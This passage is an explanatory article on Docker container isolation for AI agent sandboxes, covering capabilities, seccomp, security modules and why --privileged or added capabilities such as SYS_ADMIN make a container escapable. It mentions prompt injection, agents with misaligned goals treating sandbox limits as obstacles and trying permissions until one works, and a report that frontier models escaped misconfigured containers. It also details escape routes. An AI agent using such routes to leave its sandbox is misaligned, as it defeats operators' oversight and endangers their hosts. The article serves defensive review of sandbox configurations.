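# Docker privileged containers and added Linux capabilities in AI agent sandboxes

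## How a container is separated from its host

Docker is a program that packages software and runs it in containers on Linux. A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host, but from the inside it looks like a separate computer, with its own files, list of running programs, network address and administrator account, root. Red Hat, a Linux vendor, describes Docker containers as a wrapper around two features of the Linux kernel, namespaces and control groups. Many people who build AI agents use these containers as sandboxes, which limit what an agent's code can reach. An agent here means a language model that uses tools in a loop, including at least one that runs code or shell commands.

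Some tools an agent might use fail in a container started with Docker's default settings. Two Docker options make them work. `--cap-add` gives the container one more permission, and `--privileged` gives it nearly all of them. The risk either option adds depends on what normally separates the container from its host, the physical or virtual machine whose kernel runs the container.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, disks and network, and processes request its services through system calls. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but containers share the host's, so a container is separated from its host by restrictions that the kernel applies to some processes and not to others. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls the shared kernel a single point of failure, because a flaw in it could let a process break out of its container and take over the system. The separation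 can also fail without a bug if the person who configured the container switched a restriction off.

### The protective layers

A namespace gives a group of processes its own instance of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. Only processes in the namespace see changes to that instance. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* page lists eight types, which cover mount points (and so the visible files), process IDs, network devices and ports, message queues, the hostname, user and group IDs, the root of the control-group tree, and two of the system's clocks. Docker creates a set of namespaces each time it starts a container, so a program may have process ID 1 inside the container and a different ID on the host.

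The calendar clock, the keyring and kernel modules have no namespace, so all containers share them. The two clocks in the list are different from the calendar clock because they count time since the machine started or from some other arbitrary point. The keyring is a store in the kernel for keys and credentials, and kernel modules are pieces of code that an administrator can load into the running kernel. Only the other layers separate a container from the host for these three.

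Control groups measure and limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a group of processes uses. Docker's security documentation says that they stop a container from using up the machine's resources but play no part in keeping it from another container's data. The device controller is an exception, because it is the control-group rule that decides which hardware devices a container may open. By default it allows only a few harmless ones, such as the null device, although the manual text in Cormack's *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*, a Docker engineer's change to the program's source code, says that a default container may not access any.

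Capabilities limit what root may do. On a traditional UNIX system a process that runs as root bypasses every permission check. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided that power into separate permissions, and the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page now lists 41 of them. Docker gives a container 14 when no option changes the choice. Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* names this default set: CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FSETID, FOWNER, MKNOD, NET_RAW, SETGID, SETUID, SETFCAP, SETPCAP, NET_BIND_SERVICE, SYS_CHROOT, KILL and AUDIT_WRITE. (The kernel writes each name with the prefix CAP_.)

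Docker's reason for limiting a container's capabilities is that most work that needs real root on a server, such as managing hardware or configuring the network, happens outside the container. Its documentation gives five examples of what a reduced set can deny: mounting, opening raw network sockets, creating device files, changing file ownership and loading kernel modules. Of these, the default set denies only mounting and loading kernel modules. It includes NET_RAW, MKNOD and CHOWN, so root in an ordinary container can do the other three.

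DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process ignore the read, write and execute permissions on files. In a default container it does little harm to the host, because the container's mount namespace does not include the host's files. But if an operator shares a host directory with the container so that an agent can work on it, root in the container can ignore the permissions on the files in that directory.

The seccomp profile filters system calls. Docker's default profile is an allowlist of the calls a container may make, some of them only with particular arguments, and any other call returns an error. According to Docker's documentation, the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 calls. The Linux kernel documentation explains that the filter receives the call's number and arguments but cannot follow a pointer to data elsewhere in memory. It can therefore stop a process from opening files at all, but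 it cannot tell one file name from another. The same documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a way to reduce the amount of kernel code a process can reach.

That reduction matters most for calls that require no capability, since dropping capabilities does not block them. Docker blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because vulnerabilities in it have allowed processes to break out of containers. It also blocks sockets that connect to the kernel's cryptographic interface, in response to CVE-2026-31431, a vulnerability that could let a process raise its privileges inside a container. On some processor architectures, a program can also open a socket through socketcall, an older combined call that passes the socket's details through a pointer. The filter cannot inspect those details, so Docker blocks socketcall entirely.

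A security module is a kernel component, such as AppArmor or SELinux, that enforces rules even on root. A file's owner sets its ordinary permissions and root can override them, whereas the host's administrator sets a security module's rules. Docker ships a template for AppArmor, and Red Hat's systems include SELinux policies for containers. Docker's documentation describes such templates as an extra safety net that overlaps greatly with capabilities. The overlap is useful when somebody adds a capability, because the module's rules may still block what the capability would allow. This protection exists only where the host has a module enabled, so the same container configuration can have it on one machine and lack it on another.

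Linux presents much of its internal state as files under /proc and /sys, and some of these files describe or change settings for the whole machine. Red Hat lists /proc among the host resources that a container can still access. Docker masks some of the most sensitive files with empty substitutes and makes others read-only. It does both by mounting something over the files, so these protections hold only if the container cannot change its own mounts.

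### One system call, followed through

Suppose that an agent in a default container runs a command that tries to mount a filesystem, which means attaching a disk or some other tree of files to the files already visible. The command makes the system call mount, and the call meets these obstacles:

1. The seccomp filter runs first, as the call enters the kernel. The default profile does not allow mount, so the call returns an error and the kernel's mounting code never runs.
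2. If the profile did allow it, the kernel would check whether the process holds the capability SYS_ADMIN. The default set does not include it, and the call would fail here.
3. If the process did hold SYS_ADMIN, a security module could still refuse the mount.

The kernel usually checks the capability before it consults the security module, but for some calls, including mount, it does the reverse. Either way, a single refusal ends the call. To mount a physical disk, a process also needs the device controller's permission to open that disk. According to the Linux manual, SYS_ADMIN permits changes to the device controller's rules, so this check is weaker than it looks for a container that holds that capability.

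An operator who adds SYS_ADMIN removes both obstacles, because since Docker 1.12 the seccomp profile also allows the system calls that go with each added capability. For SYS_ADMIN, this change allowed mount and eleven other calls, including those that create and join namespaces. In versions 1.10 and 1.11 the profile was fixed, so the filter still blocked the calls that an added capability was meant to permit. Cormack, who made the change, expected users with this problem to turn the filter off entirely or use --privileged.

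The tests that accompany the change show how closely the filter and the capability check are now tied. One test program makes the call that turns on process accounting. The call should be refused in a default container, and also in one with SYS_ADMIN added, because accounting has its own capability, SYS_PACCT. With SYS_PACCT added, the program passes both the filter and the capability check, and fails only because a file it names does not exist. Another test drops all the container's capabilities and adds only SYS_ADMIN, which is enough to create new namespaces.

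Cormack's arrangement is a sensible compromise, because a seccomp filter that adjusts to the container's capabilities still blocks more than no filter. But it means a reviewer should not treat the profile as a second line of defence against a capability the operator has added. Cormack advises against running containers with SYS_ADMIN because it "does give full access to the host machine".

### The five capability sets

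Saying that a process "holds" a capability is imprecise, because the kernel keeps five sets of capabilities for each thread (a single strand of execution within a process).

| Set | Role |
|---|---|
| Effective | The capabilities that the kernel consults when it makes a check |
| Permitted | The limit on the effective set; a thread can switch these capabilities on and off |
| Inheritable | Capabilities that a thread keeps when it starts a new program, and that the new program can use if its file carries a matching mark |
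| Bounding | The upper limit on what a thread can gain by starting a new program |
| Ambient | Capabilities that stay usable when an ordinary user's process starts an ordinary program |

The sets matter in practice because the kernel recalculates them whenever a process starts a new program, and an agent's shell does that all the time. In the Linux manual's notation, P stands for a set of the thread before the change, P' for the same set afterwards, and F for capabilities recorded on the program's file. The sign & keeps what two sets have in common, and | joins them:

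```
P'(permitted) = (P(inheritable) & F(inheritable))
              | (F(permitted) & P(bounding))
              | P'(ambient)
```

For root there is a special rule. The kernel treats the file as if it carried every capability, so both F terms drop out. The ambient term drops out too, because every ambient capability is by definition also inheritable. What remains is:

```
P'(permitted) = P(inheritable) | P(bounding)
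P'(effective) = P'(permitted)
```

A root process that drops a capability from its effective and permitted sets regains it when it starts another program, provided the capability is still in the bounding set. If a wrapper script drops capabilities this way and then launches the agent's shell as root, the shell gets them back unless the script also removed them from the bounding set. A thread that removes a capability from its bounding set cannot add it back, and neither can any children it creates afterwards.

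A process that switches from root to an ordinary user normally loses its permitted, effective and ambient capabilities but keeps its bounding set. If the container's image includes a set-user-ID-root program such as sudo, which runs as root no matter who starts it, that program runs with whatever capabilities the bounding set allows. The bounding set is therefore the one to check when reviewing a container, even if its agent runs as an ordinary user.

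### Which user namespace the check refers to

A process holds a capability in a particular user namespace. A user namespace has its own user IDs, so a process can be root inside it and an ordinary user outside. Every Linux system starts with one, the initial user namespace, and others can be nested below it. According to the Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)* page, a capability held in one user namespace also applies in all the namespaces below it, but not in those above it.

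The kernel checks for a capability in a particular user namespace, which depends on what the call would change. Every network, mount, hostname or other non-user namespace is permanently owned by the user namespace its creator belonged to when creating it. When a process tries to change the hostname, the kernel checks whether it has SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its hostname namespace. When the call would change something that has no namespace, the process needs the capability in the initial user namespace. The manual's examples are setting the calendar clock (SYS_TIME), loading a kernel module (SYS_MODULE) and creating a device file (MKNOD).

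These mechanisms would confine a container well if it had its own user namespace. Docker has been able to use one to map a container's root to an ordinary user on the host since version 1.10, but its documentation describes the feature as "available but not enabled by default". In an ordinary container, root is therefore the same user as root on the host, though with fewer capabilities, and it holds those capabilities in the initial user namespace. This lets it pass checks meant only for the host's root, as long as it has the capability they require. For example, Linux allows a process to mount disk-based filesystems only if it holds SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace. A process with SYS_ADMIN in a lower namespace can mount only certain virtual filesystems, such as temporary storage in memory. A Docker container with SYS_ADMIN added and no user namespace of its own holds the capability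 in the initial namespace, so this restriction does not apply to it.

Two examples in Red Hat's guide look alike on the command line but have very different effects. In the first, an operator adds SYS_TIME so that a program in the container can keep the clock accurate. The host and all its containers share one calendar clock, so the program sets the time for all of them. In the second, an operator adds NET_ADMIN, which covers network interfaces, firewall rules and routing tables. Docker gives each container its own network namespace, so the agent's code changes the container's routes and firewall rules, not the host's.

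The kernel checks NET_ADMIN against the host's initial user namespace, because that namespace owns the container's network namespace. Docker's daemon, the background program that starts containers, is in the initial user namespace when it creates the network namespace. The check succeeds, but the effects of NET_ADMIN stay local because the call acts on the container's own network namespace. If an operator runs the container directly on the host's network, as Docker allows, the same capability lets the container reconfigure the host's network.

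A comment on Launchpad, a site that hosts software projects and their planning documents, says the manual pages rarely specify in which namespace a process must hold a required capability. It adds that such details would soon be out of date, because checks are still slowly being converted from the initial user namespace to narrower ones. SYS_ADMIN is the worst case because it covers some operations checked against the initial namespace and others checked against narrower ones. Changing a hostname affects only the container, while changing the device controller's rules can expose the host's hardware. The manual's notes to kernel developers say SYS_ADMIN could plausibly be called "the new root".

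### Why an agent changes the risk

Docker's security documentation addresses the threat of an intruder breaking into a container. It argues that a reduced set of capabilities makes serious damage much harder "even if an intruder manages to escalate to root within a container", and its example of an ordinary workload is a web application. The intruder must first find a flaw in the application and use it to run code. Most web services run most of the time without such an intrusion, and during that time any capability they don't need goes unused.

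AI agents are designed to run code. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a proposal for a lighter kind of sandbox, describes coding assistants that routinely execute shell commands proposed by the model, scripts from package registries, build steps, and third-party plugins, none of which a human has reviewed. A single task may involve dozens of these executions a minute. The paper's threat model assumes that the sandboxed process may be running code under an attacker's influence.

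An agent can cause harm for several reasons. The model may make a mistake, such as deleting a directory it should have kept. In a prompt injection, it follows an instruction that somebody planted in a web page, a file or the output of a tool, as if the instruction came from its user. The model may also pursue a goal that its operator did not intend, for instance by treating the limits of the sandbox as an obstacle to finishing its task. Wang and Zheng cover mistakes and planted instructions but not misaligned goals. The same considerations apply to configuring a container in all three cases, because the code starts inside with every capability the container has, and the kernel's checks do not depend on why a process makes a call.

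An accident harms whatever is within the code's reach, but an agent with a planted instruction or a misaligned goal can look for a way out of the container, trying one permission after another until something works. This is a reason to judge a capability by everything it permits, more than by the task it was requested for.

Privileges are also harder to configure for an agent than for a web server, whose operator can find out in advance which privileged operations the program performs. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent decides what to run as it works, so a fixed policy must be in place before the agent has made those decisions. An operator who cannot predict which tools an agent will call may be tempted to grant more privileges than any one task needs.

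*Sandlock* treats the host's kernel as trusted and kernel vulnerabilities as out of scope. This assumption is common but optimistic for agents, because code that is already running can attempt a kernel exploit without first breaking in. The blocks on io_uring and the cryptographic sockets exist because such vulnerabilities do occur.

These layers protect the host, but they do little to protect what the operator has put in the container, such as source code, access tokens and customer files. An agent with a network connection can send any of these to an outside party without any added capabilities.

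## What the --privileged flag changes

`--privileged` switches off most of these layers. According to Dan Walsh, who leads container engineering at Red Hat, the flag makes the program that starts the container skip its usual security constraints, rather than adding any privilege. The container's processes then have whatever rights that program has. Docker's daemon normally runs as root on the host, so root in a privileged Docker container has nearly the same power as root on the host.

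Docker's reference page for the run command lists seven changes. The container gets all capabilities, access to all host devices, a writable /sys and writable control-group mounts. It loses the default seccomp profile, the default AppArmor profile and its SELinux label.

### Capabilities

With `--privileged`, root in a container has all 41 capabilities instead of the default 14, so the kernel's capability checks no longer stop it from mounting a disk, loading a kernel module or restarting the machine. Unless the container has its own user namespace, its root passes the same checks as the host's root.

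The flag also makes a configuration harder to review. A reviewer who sees SYS_TIME added can ask why the agent needs to set the clock, but `--privileged` grants 27 extra capabilities without showing which of them, if any, the task needs.

A privileged container gets every capability available in Docker's current environment, according to *utils.go* in Docker's source code. That can be fewer than 41 capabilities on an older kernel, or when Docker is itself running inside a container with a restricted set.

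### System calls

Many of the system calls that the default seccomp profile blocks, such as those that load kernel modules or restart the machine, also require a capability. `--privileged` disables the profile and grants the capability. Other calls, including those for io_uring, the cryptographic sockets and the kernel's keyring, are blocked only by the profile. Docker also blocks some uses of `personality`, an old compatibility call, because the kernel code behind it is poorly tested and may contain many vulnerabilities.

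Without Docker's filter, code in the container can reach more of the kernel, which gives an agent more code in which to find a usable bug. Datadog Security Labs points out that the filter would have blocked several past exploits.

Some operators run the agent as an ordinary user inside a privileged container as a safeguard. This helps because the agent's processes normally start without any capabilities, but `--privileged` still disables the seccomp filter for every process in the container, whichever user runs it.

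### Security modules

Docker applies its default AppArmor profile to every container that is not privileged, if the host supports AppArmor. A log entry in Docker's AppArmor guide shows the profile blocking ptrace, a system call that lets one process inspect and control another. System updates can accidentally unload the profile, so the Docker daemon checks for it when starting a container and reloads it if necessary.

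Docker's source code sets a privileged container's AppArmor profile to "unconfined" unless the operator has named a profile. An operator who needs the flag can therefore keep AppArmor by naming one. That profile would have to make up for several other protections that the flag removes, so it would need stricter rules than a profile for an ordinary container.

SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its policy determines which labels each process may access. A container's processes normally have the label container_t and may read, write or execute only files labelled container_file_t. A process that escapes the container's mount namespace still can't access the host's own files, because they have other labels. This is why Walsh considers SELinux the best tool for controlling break-outs through the filesystem. With `--privileged`, a container that root starts gets the label spc_t,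 which confines it no further than the program that launched it, so the host loses this protection against a break-out.

### Devices

A default container can open only a few harmless devices. Docker's source code from 2017 gives a privileged container every device on the host, with a single rule that lets it read, write and create all of them. Datadog's *Containers should not run in privileged mode*, which restates a rule from a widely used security checklist called the CIS Docker Benchmark, also says the flag lifts every limit the device controller enforces.

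Disks matter most here. The container's mount namespace hides the host's files, but a process that can read and write the host's disk directly can reach them without going through the host's directory tree. File ownership and permissions do not block it either, because the kernel checks them only when a process opens a file in the normal way.

An operator can use `--device` to give a container a single device and choose whether the container may read it, write to it or create it. In one of Docker's examples, a container has read-only access to a disk, so a partitioning tool inside it cannot write the partition table. In privileged mode, Docker ignores these permissions. A container started with both options can write to every disk, even if `--device` lists only one and marks it read-only.

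### Writable kernel files

By default, Docker mounts /sys read-only inside a container, so even a process with capabilities cannot change the kernel settings there. The `--privileged` flag makes /sys writable. Many of these settings concern hardware and drivers, which have no namespace, so changing them in the container affects the whole machine.

The control-group mounts contain the files that set limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes. A container cannot use these files to change its own limits if the mounts are read-only. If they are writable, root in the container can create new groups and change settings, so a memory limit no longer reliably stops a runaway agent from exhausting the host.

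Writable control-group mounts do not prove that a container is privileged, because Docker also makes them writable when the operator has turned on user namespaces. A comment in Docker's source code describes this as a temporary measure until the kernel can handle the mounts properly in a user namespace.

The `--privileged` flag also stops Docker from masking sensitive files under /proc and making others read-only, an eighth change that appears in the same source file but not in Docker's list. Red Hat demonstrates this with Podman, its alternative to Docker. Podman mounts substitutes over several files in a default container, including a view of the kernel's memory and a list of its keys, but mounts none with `--privileged`.

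### Why the remaining namespaces do not confine root

The `--privileged` flag does not change a container's namespaces, which Red Hat says sometimes surprises users. Sharing the host's namespaces takes separate options. In Walsh's demonstration, the process list shows a single process in a container with its own process-ID namespace, but runs to 421 lines in one that shares the host's. Docker's source code also sets each namespace from its own option, regardless of `--privileged`.

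A privileged container can look well confined from inside because the agent sees its own files, a short list of processes and a private network address, as it would in a default container.

No namespace isolates the disks, the calendar clock or the kernel's modules, and root in a privileged container can access all three without exploiting a software bug. A module runs as part of the kernel, which creates and enforces every namespace, so code that can load a module is no longer restricted by namespaces. Root can also use the SYS_ADMIN capability to move into other namespaces, which doesn't require a bug either.

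A user namespace would limit what root's capabilities apply to, but the flag does not add one.

Docker says that a privileged container has "nearly all the same access to the host" as processes outside containers. Namespaces account for most of the remaining difference, but root can get around them, so the difference should not reassure a reviewer. If the host is a virtual machine set up for a single agent, there is less on it to lose, but the container is no harder to escape.

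### Reading a capability mask

A reviewer can tell which capabilities a running container has from the numbers that the kernel reports for a process's five capability sets. The kernel stores each set as a row of bits, one per capability. The row was originally 32 bits long and is now 64, as Red Hat explains. Each capability has a fixed position in the row, starting with 0 for CHOWN, and its bit is 1 if the set contains it. The kernel prints the row in hexadecimal, where each digit represents four bits, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1.

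For a default Docker container the bounding set reads a80425fb, after some leading zeros. To decode it, start with the rightmost digit, which covers capabilities 0 to 3. The digit b is 11, or 8 + 2 + 1, so capabilities 3, 1 and 0 are in the set and capability 2 is not. The other digits work the same way:

| Digit, from the right | Capability numbers | Bits | In the set | Not in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
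| b | 3 to 0 | 1011 | FOWNER, DAC_OVERRIDE, CHOWN | DAC_READ_SEARCH |
| f | 7 to 4 | 1111 | SETUID, SETGID, KILL, FSETID | |
| 5 | 11 to 8 | 0101 | NET_BIND_SERVICE, SETPCAP | NET_BROADCAST, LINUX_IMMUTABLE |
| 2 | 15 to 12 | 0010 | NET_RAW | IPC_OWNER, IPC_LOCK, NET_ADMIN |
| 4 | 19 to 16 | 0100 | SYS_CHROOT | SYS_PTRACE, SYS_RAWIO, SYS_MODULE |
| 0 | 23 to 20 | 0000 | | SYS_NICE, SYS_BOOT, SYS_ADMIN, SYS_PACCT |
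| 8 | 27 to 24 | 1000 | MKNOD | SYS_TTY_CONFIG, SYS_TIME, SYS_RESOURCE |
| a | 31 to 28 | 1010 | SETFCAP, AUDIT_WRITE | AUDIT_CONTROL, LEASE |

The fourth column lists the 14 default capabilities. A personal blog post, *Docker Runtime Capabilities* (2019), decodes the same mask to the same list.

Adding one capability changes one hexadecimal digit of the mask. For example, adding SYS_ADMIN to the default set changes the mask from a80425fb to a82425fb. SYS_ADMIN is capability number 21, which has the value 2 within its digit, so that digit changes from 0 to 2.

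On a kernel with 41 capabilities, a privileged container's capability mask is 1ffffffffff. The ten f's cover capabilities 0 to 39, and the leading 1 covers capability 40. Older kernels have fewer capabilities. Version 5.8 added BPF and PERFMON, and version 5.9 added CHECKPOINT_RESTORE, according to the Linux manual. A kernel with only 38 capabilities shows 3fffffffff for a container that has all of them, so a check that searches only for 1ffffffffff would miss it.

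Which capability set the reviewer reads also matters, because an agent running as an ordinary user in a privileged container normally has an effective set of all zeros but still has a bounding set of 1ffffffffff.

### How --cap-add=ALL differs

An operator can also give a container every capability with `--cap-add=ALL`. The mask is then the same as for a privileged container, but the other layers are different when the container starts:

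| | Default container | `--cap-add=ALL` | `--privileged` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | All 41 | All 41 |
| Bounding set | a80425fb | 1ffffffffff | 1ffffffffff |
| `--cap-drop` with a named capability | Removes it | Removes it | Has no effect |
| Seccomp profile | Default | Default, plus the calls that go with the added capabilities | None by default |
| AppArmor profile | Default | Default | None, unless the operator names one |
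| SELinux label | Confined | Confined | Unconfined |
| Devices | A few harmless ones | A few harmless ones | All |
| /sys | Read-only | Read-only | Writable |
| Control-group mounts | Read-only | Read-only | Writable |
| Sensitive files under /proc | Masked or read-only | Masked or read-only | Exposed |
| Namespaces | Docker's usual set | Docker's usual set | Docker's usual set |

A container with all capabilities is less protected than the middle column suggests, because it has SYS_ADMIN. Root can use that capability to change the container's mounts and the device controller's rules, and so may be able to undo the protections for devices, /sys, the control-group mounts and /proc. The seccomp profile still blocks calls that no capability unlocks, such as those for io_uring and the keyring, and a security module, if the host has one, may still refuse some operations. These are advantages over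 `--privileged`, but they do not make `--cap-add=ALL` suitable for unreviewed code.

`--cap-drop` also works differently with the two options. If a container is privileged, Docker gives it the full set of capabilities without reading the lists of capabilities to add and drop. A container started with `--privileged` and `--cap-drop=SYS_ADMIN` therefore still has SYS_ADMIN. Datadog gives this as a reason not to use `--privileged`.

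With `--cap-add=ALL`, Docker grants every capability except those the operator drops by name. Dropping SYS_ADMIN this way changes the mask to 1ffffdfffff. But if the operator specifies both `--cap-add=ALL` and `--cap-drop=ALL`, the container gets every capability, because Docker looks for each capability's own name in the drop list and finds only `ALL`.

### Docker's warning and the flag's purpose

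Docker warns that a container run with `--privileged` "is not a securely sandboxed process" and that it can get a root shell on the host and take control of the system. By Docker's own account, then, a privileged container is not a secure sandbox for an AI agent.

*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) reports that, when asked to, frontier models reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations, including privileged mode.

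Docker says the flag is for special cases, such as running Docker within Docker, and recommends adding individual capabilities instead for most uses. The current wording comes from Karlsson's documentation change, *docs: clarify what the --privileged flag does*, which was intended to make the permissions and risks clearer.

Docker's own example shows how easily someone can use `--privileged` for a task that needs much less. A command that mounts temporary storage in memory fails in a default container and succeeds in a privileged one. The missing permission is SYS_ADMIN, which is itself dangerous, but the flag also gives the container access to the host's disks and removes the seccomp filter. The same page describes the `--tmpfs` option, which makes Docker mount the storage before the program starts, so the container needs no additional capability.

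Walsh writes that he dislikes the flag for this reason and wishes users would work out which privileges their containers need. Operators can turn off each layer separately. Disabling only the seccomp profile or the SELinux label still needs a good justification, but it leaves the other layers in place.

### Podman without root

The flag has a different effect when an ordinary user starts the container with Podman. Docker's command-line program sends the request to a daemon, and the daemon's rights, not the user's, determine what the container can do. Someone without the root password can therefore gain root's power over the host if the daemon accepts their requests. A reviewer of Karlsson's change called starting a privileged container a prime example of the "bad things" people could do with access to the daemon.

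A Podman container started by a non-root user is called "rootless". According to Podman's *--privileged* manual page, a rootless container cannot have more privileges than the account that launched it, and a privileged container has the same access to devices as the user who launches it. An ordinary user usually cannot write directly to the host's disks, so a privileged container launched by that user cannot either.

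The difference comes from the user namespace. Podman always uses one for a rootless container, and `--privileged` does not remove it. The container's root gets the full list of capabilities, but they apply only within that namespace. Red Hat gives the example of SETUID, which lets a process change its user ID. A process with SETUID in a rootless container can switch only to the IDs mapped into its namespace, while one in a container that root started without a user namespace can switch to any user ID on the system.

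A full capability mask may therefore give a process control of the host in one container and very little power in another, so a reviewer needs to know which user namespace the mask applies to. The reviewer also needs to know whether root started Podman, because in that case the flag is as dangerous as it is with Docker. Docker also has a rootless mode, but an operator must opt into it, according to Docker's documentation.

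A rootless privileged container still provides weaker isolation than a rootless default one. In privileged mode, Podman turns off the seccomp filter and the separation that AppArmor or SELinux provides, so the agent's code can reach more of the kernel and could still take over the host through a kernel bug. An agent that escaped the container could also read whatever the launching user can, which on a developer's laptop usually includes source code, saved passwords and the keys to other machines.

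## Judging a single added capability

Docker advises most users to add individual capabilities instead of using `--privileged`, but adding some single capabilities weakens isolation as much as the flag does. SYS_MODULE lets root in a container load its own code into the host's kernel, while NET_ADMIN usually lets it change only the container's own network. Docker's short descriptions do little to distinguish such cases. *Running containers* has one line for each of the 27 capabilities an operator can add, and its line for SYS_ADMIN mentions only "a range of system administration operations".

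Three questions give a better idea of the risk:

1. Does the capability act on something that the whole host shares, such as its disks, hardware or kernel?
2. Does another layer still block it? The seccomp profile, a security module, the device controller or a read-only mount may stop an operation that the capability would allow.
3. How much kernel code does it open? A capability lets a process reach code that other processes cannot, and any bug in that code is a possible way out of the container.

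A capability is host-equivalent if it can give a process control of the host without exploiting a software bug, assuming the container has no user namespace of its own. Access to a shared resource does not always give that control. For example, a process with SYS_TIME can set the host's clock, which may disrupt scheduled jobs and certificate checks, but it cannot use the clock to run its own code on the host.

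If a capability's effects stay inside the container, most of the remaining risk comes from bugs in the shared kernel. A reader quoted in *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*, on the Linux developer news site LWN, suspects that developers write code behind a capability check less carefully because they assume any process with the capability is trustworthy. That assumption fails when an agent runs code that nobody has reviewed.

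### What an added capability unlocks in the seccomp profile

The seccomp profile can offer less remaining protection than it seems to, because Docker adjusts it to the container's capabilities at startup. Some of its rules apply only if the container has a particular capability.

Docker also publishes a list of the most important calls that the profile blocks, and many entries name a capability that the kernel requires for the same call. The list pairs the calls that load and unload kernel modules with SYS_MODULE, the calls that open hardware ports with SYS_RAWIO, and two calls that read and write another process's memory with SYS_PTRACE. The list describes a container with the default capabilities, so a reader who does not know about the conditional rules could think that the filter still blocks these calls after an operator adds the capability.

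Some older guidance makes that claim outright. Tenable's *5.21 Ensure the default seccomp profile is not Disabled*, an automated check that follows the CIS Docker Benchmark, states that from Docker 1.10 on, the profile blocks system calls regardless of any capabilities added with `--cap-add`. This has been wrong since version 1.12, when Cormack's change introduced the conditional rules. Tenable has marked the check as deprecated.

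A reviewer who relies on the old guidance may approve SYS_ADMIN, believing that the filter will still prevent mounting. An operator whose tool fails may follow the check's other suggestions and write a custom profile or turn the filter off. The filter's conditional rules already allow the system calls that the added capability is for. Turning the filter off also allows calls that no capability unlocks, such as those for io_uring.

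The same seccomp filter applies to every process in the container, including those that run as an ordinary user. Linux normally lets a process create a user namespace without any capability. Docker's default filter blocks this, but adding SYS_ADMIN lifts the block for every process in the container. Unless the host has its own restriction, an agent without root can then create a user namespace and hold NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW and other capabilities inside it. These capabilities give the agent no power over the host's own resources, but they let it reach more of the kernel's code.

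None of the system calls on Docker's list depends on NET_ADMIN or NET_RAW. Programs change routes and firewall rules by sending requests to the kernel through sockets, and the seccomp filter cannot read the contents of those requests. The seccomp profile therefore does almost nothing to limit the use of NET_ADMIN once an operator adds it.

### How many capabilities amount to root

The argument that one capability can give a process all the others is older than Docker. In January 2011, Brad Spengler, the developer of the grsecurity security patches for Linux, examined which capabilities a process could use to become full root. His *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution* separates capabilities that lead to root on almost any system from those that do so only in particular situations.

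Accounts of Spengler's total differ. A message signed dave on the security mailing list Dailydave quotes him as counting 18 of the 35 capabilities Linux then had, while a comment on LWN by drag (2011), in *Spengler*, gives 20. Spengler called the 18 "a good start", so he may have added two more later.

Linux now has 41 capabilities. Spengler's 20 would be just under half of them if none of the six new ones led to root and nothing else had changed. But kernel developers have changed many of the checks since 2011, so the true number that lead to root could be higher or lower.

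His count also does not apply directly to containers, because he explicitly left out containment such as process-ID namespaces and SELinux. For example, DAC_OVERRIDE is effectively equivalent to root on an ordinary machine, because a process that can change any file can change the system's own programs. But it does little harm in a container that shares no host directories.

As drag points out, Spengler also assumed that an attacker fully controls the process that holds the capability. That is reasonable for an agent process that runs unreviewed code.

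A year after Spengler's post, Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, measured how far the broadest capability had spread through the kernel. Michael Kerrisk, a longtime maintainer of the Linux manual pages, counted the places in the kernel's source code that use each capability:

| Kernel | Code counted | Uses of SYS_ADMIN | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.2 | Without drivers and non-x86 code | 23 of 147 | 16% |
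| Linux 3.2 | Without drivers and non-x86 code | 167 of 552 | 30% |
| Linux 3.2 | All | 451 of 1,167 | 38.6% |
| Linux 5.2 | All | Not given | Just over 45% |

The last row comes from a comment Kerrisk made in the LWN discussion in August 2019. He attributes the growth to nobody coordinating how developers use capabilities. A developer who adds a privileged feature looks through the list, finds little guidance, and chooses the capability whose name suggests system administrators.

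In a mailing-list exchange that Openwall (2016) archives, one participant defended the breadth of SYS_ADMIN, saying that a program which uses one administrative feature will very likely use others. Another replied that the capability is so broad that a process with it "may as well be root". The defence makes some sense for a program that exists to administer a machine, but not for an agent sandbox, where an operator may add SYS_ADMIN for a single mount and give the agent's code every other operation the capability covers.

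A commenter on Kerrisk's article raised a more practical objection to splitting up SYS_ADMIN. He wanted new privileged features to go under SYS_ADMIN, which people already know is equivalent to root. If developers put them under other capabilities, a kernel update could give his containers powers he never meant to grant. The same concern applies to agent sandboxes, because an operator approves a capability by name, but what it permits depends on the kernel version.

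Kernel developers have split off some of SYS_ADMIN's functions since 2012. They created PERFMON in Linux 5.8 to separate performance monitoring from the "overloaded" SYS_ADMIN, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual page. They added BPF in the same version. The kernel still accepts SYS_ADMIN for these functions so that older programs keep working, as Kerrisk had suggested for such splits. An operator can therefore grant a monitoring tool less than SYS_ADMIN, but SYS_ADMIN has not become weaker. In 2020, LWN wrote that SYS_ADMIN was unlikely to stop being the "not-so-new root" soon, though few programs might eventually need it.

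Kerrisk's figures measure how broad a capability is, not how dangerous it is. Many of the uses he counted are in drivers for devices that a container cannot normally open. The figure for a 2026 kernel might be above or below 45%, but one operation that gives control of the host is enough to make SYS_ADMIN host-equivalent.

### Ten capabilities compared

The table assumes a container that Docker started with its default seccomp profile and its own process-ID and network namespaces, but no user namespace.

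| Capability | Legitimate use | What it reaches | What can change the risk | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS_ADMIN | Mounting filesystems, managing namespaces | Mounts, namespaces, device-controller rules and much else | A security module may refuse some operations | Host-equivalent |
| SYS_MODULE | Loading drivers | The running kernel | The host may accept only signed modules | Host-equivalent |
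| SYS_RAWIO | Controlling hardware directly | Hardware ports | Processor type; the kernel's lockdown mode | Host-equivalent |
| DAC_READ_SEARCH | Backups | Host files on a filesystem that the container partly shares | Which filesystems the container can see | Host-equivalent |
| SYS_BOOT | Restarting a machine or replacing its kernel | The kernel that the host runs next | Whether the seccomp profile still blocks kernel loading | Host-equivalent |
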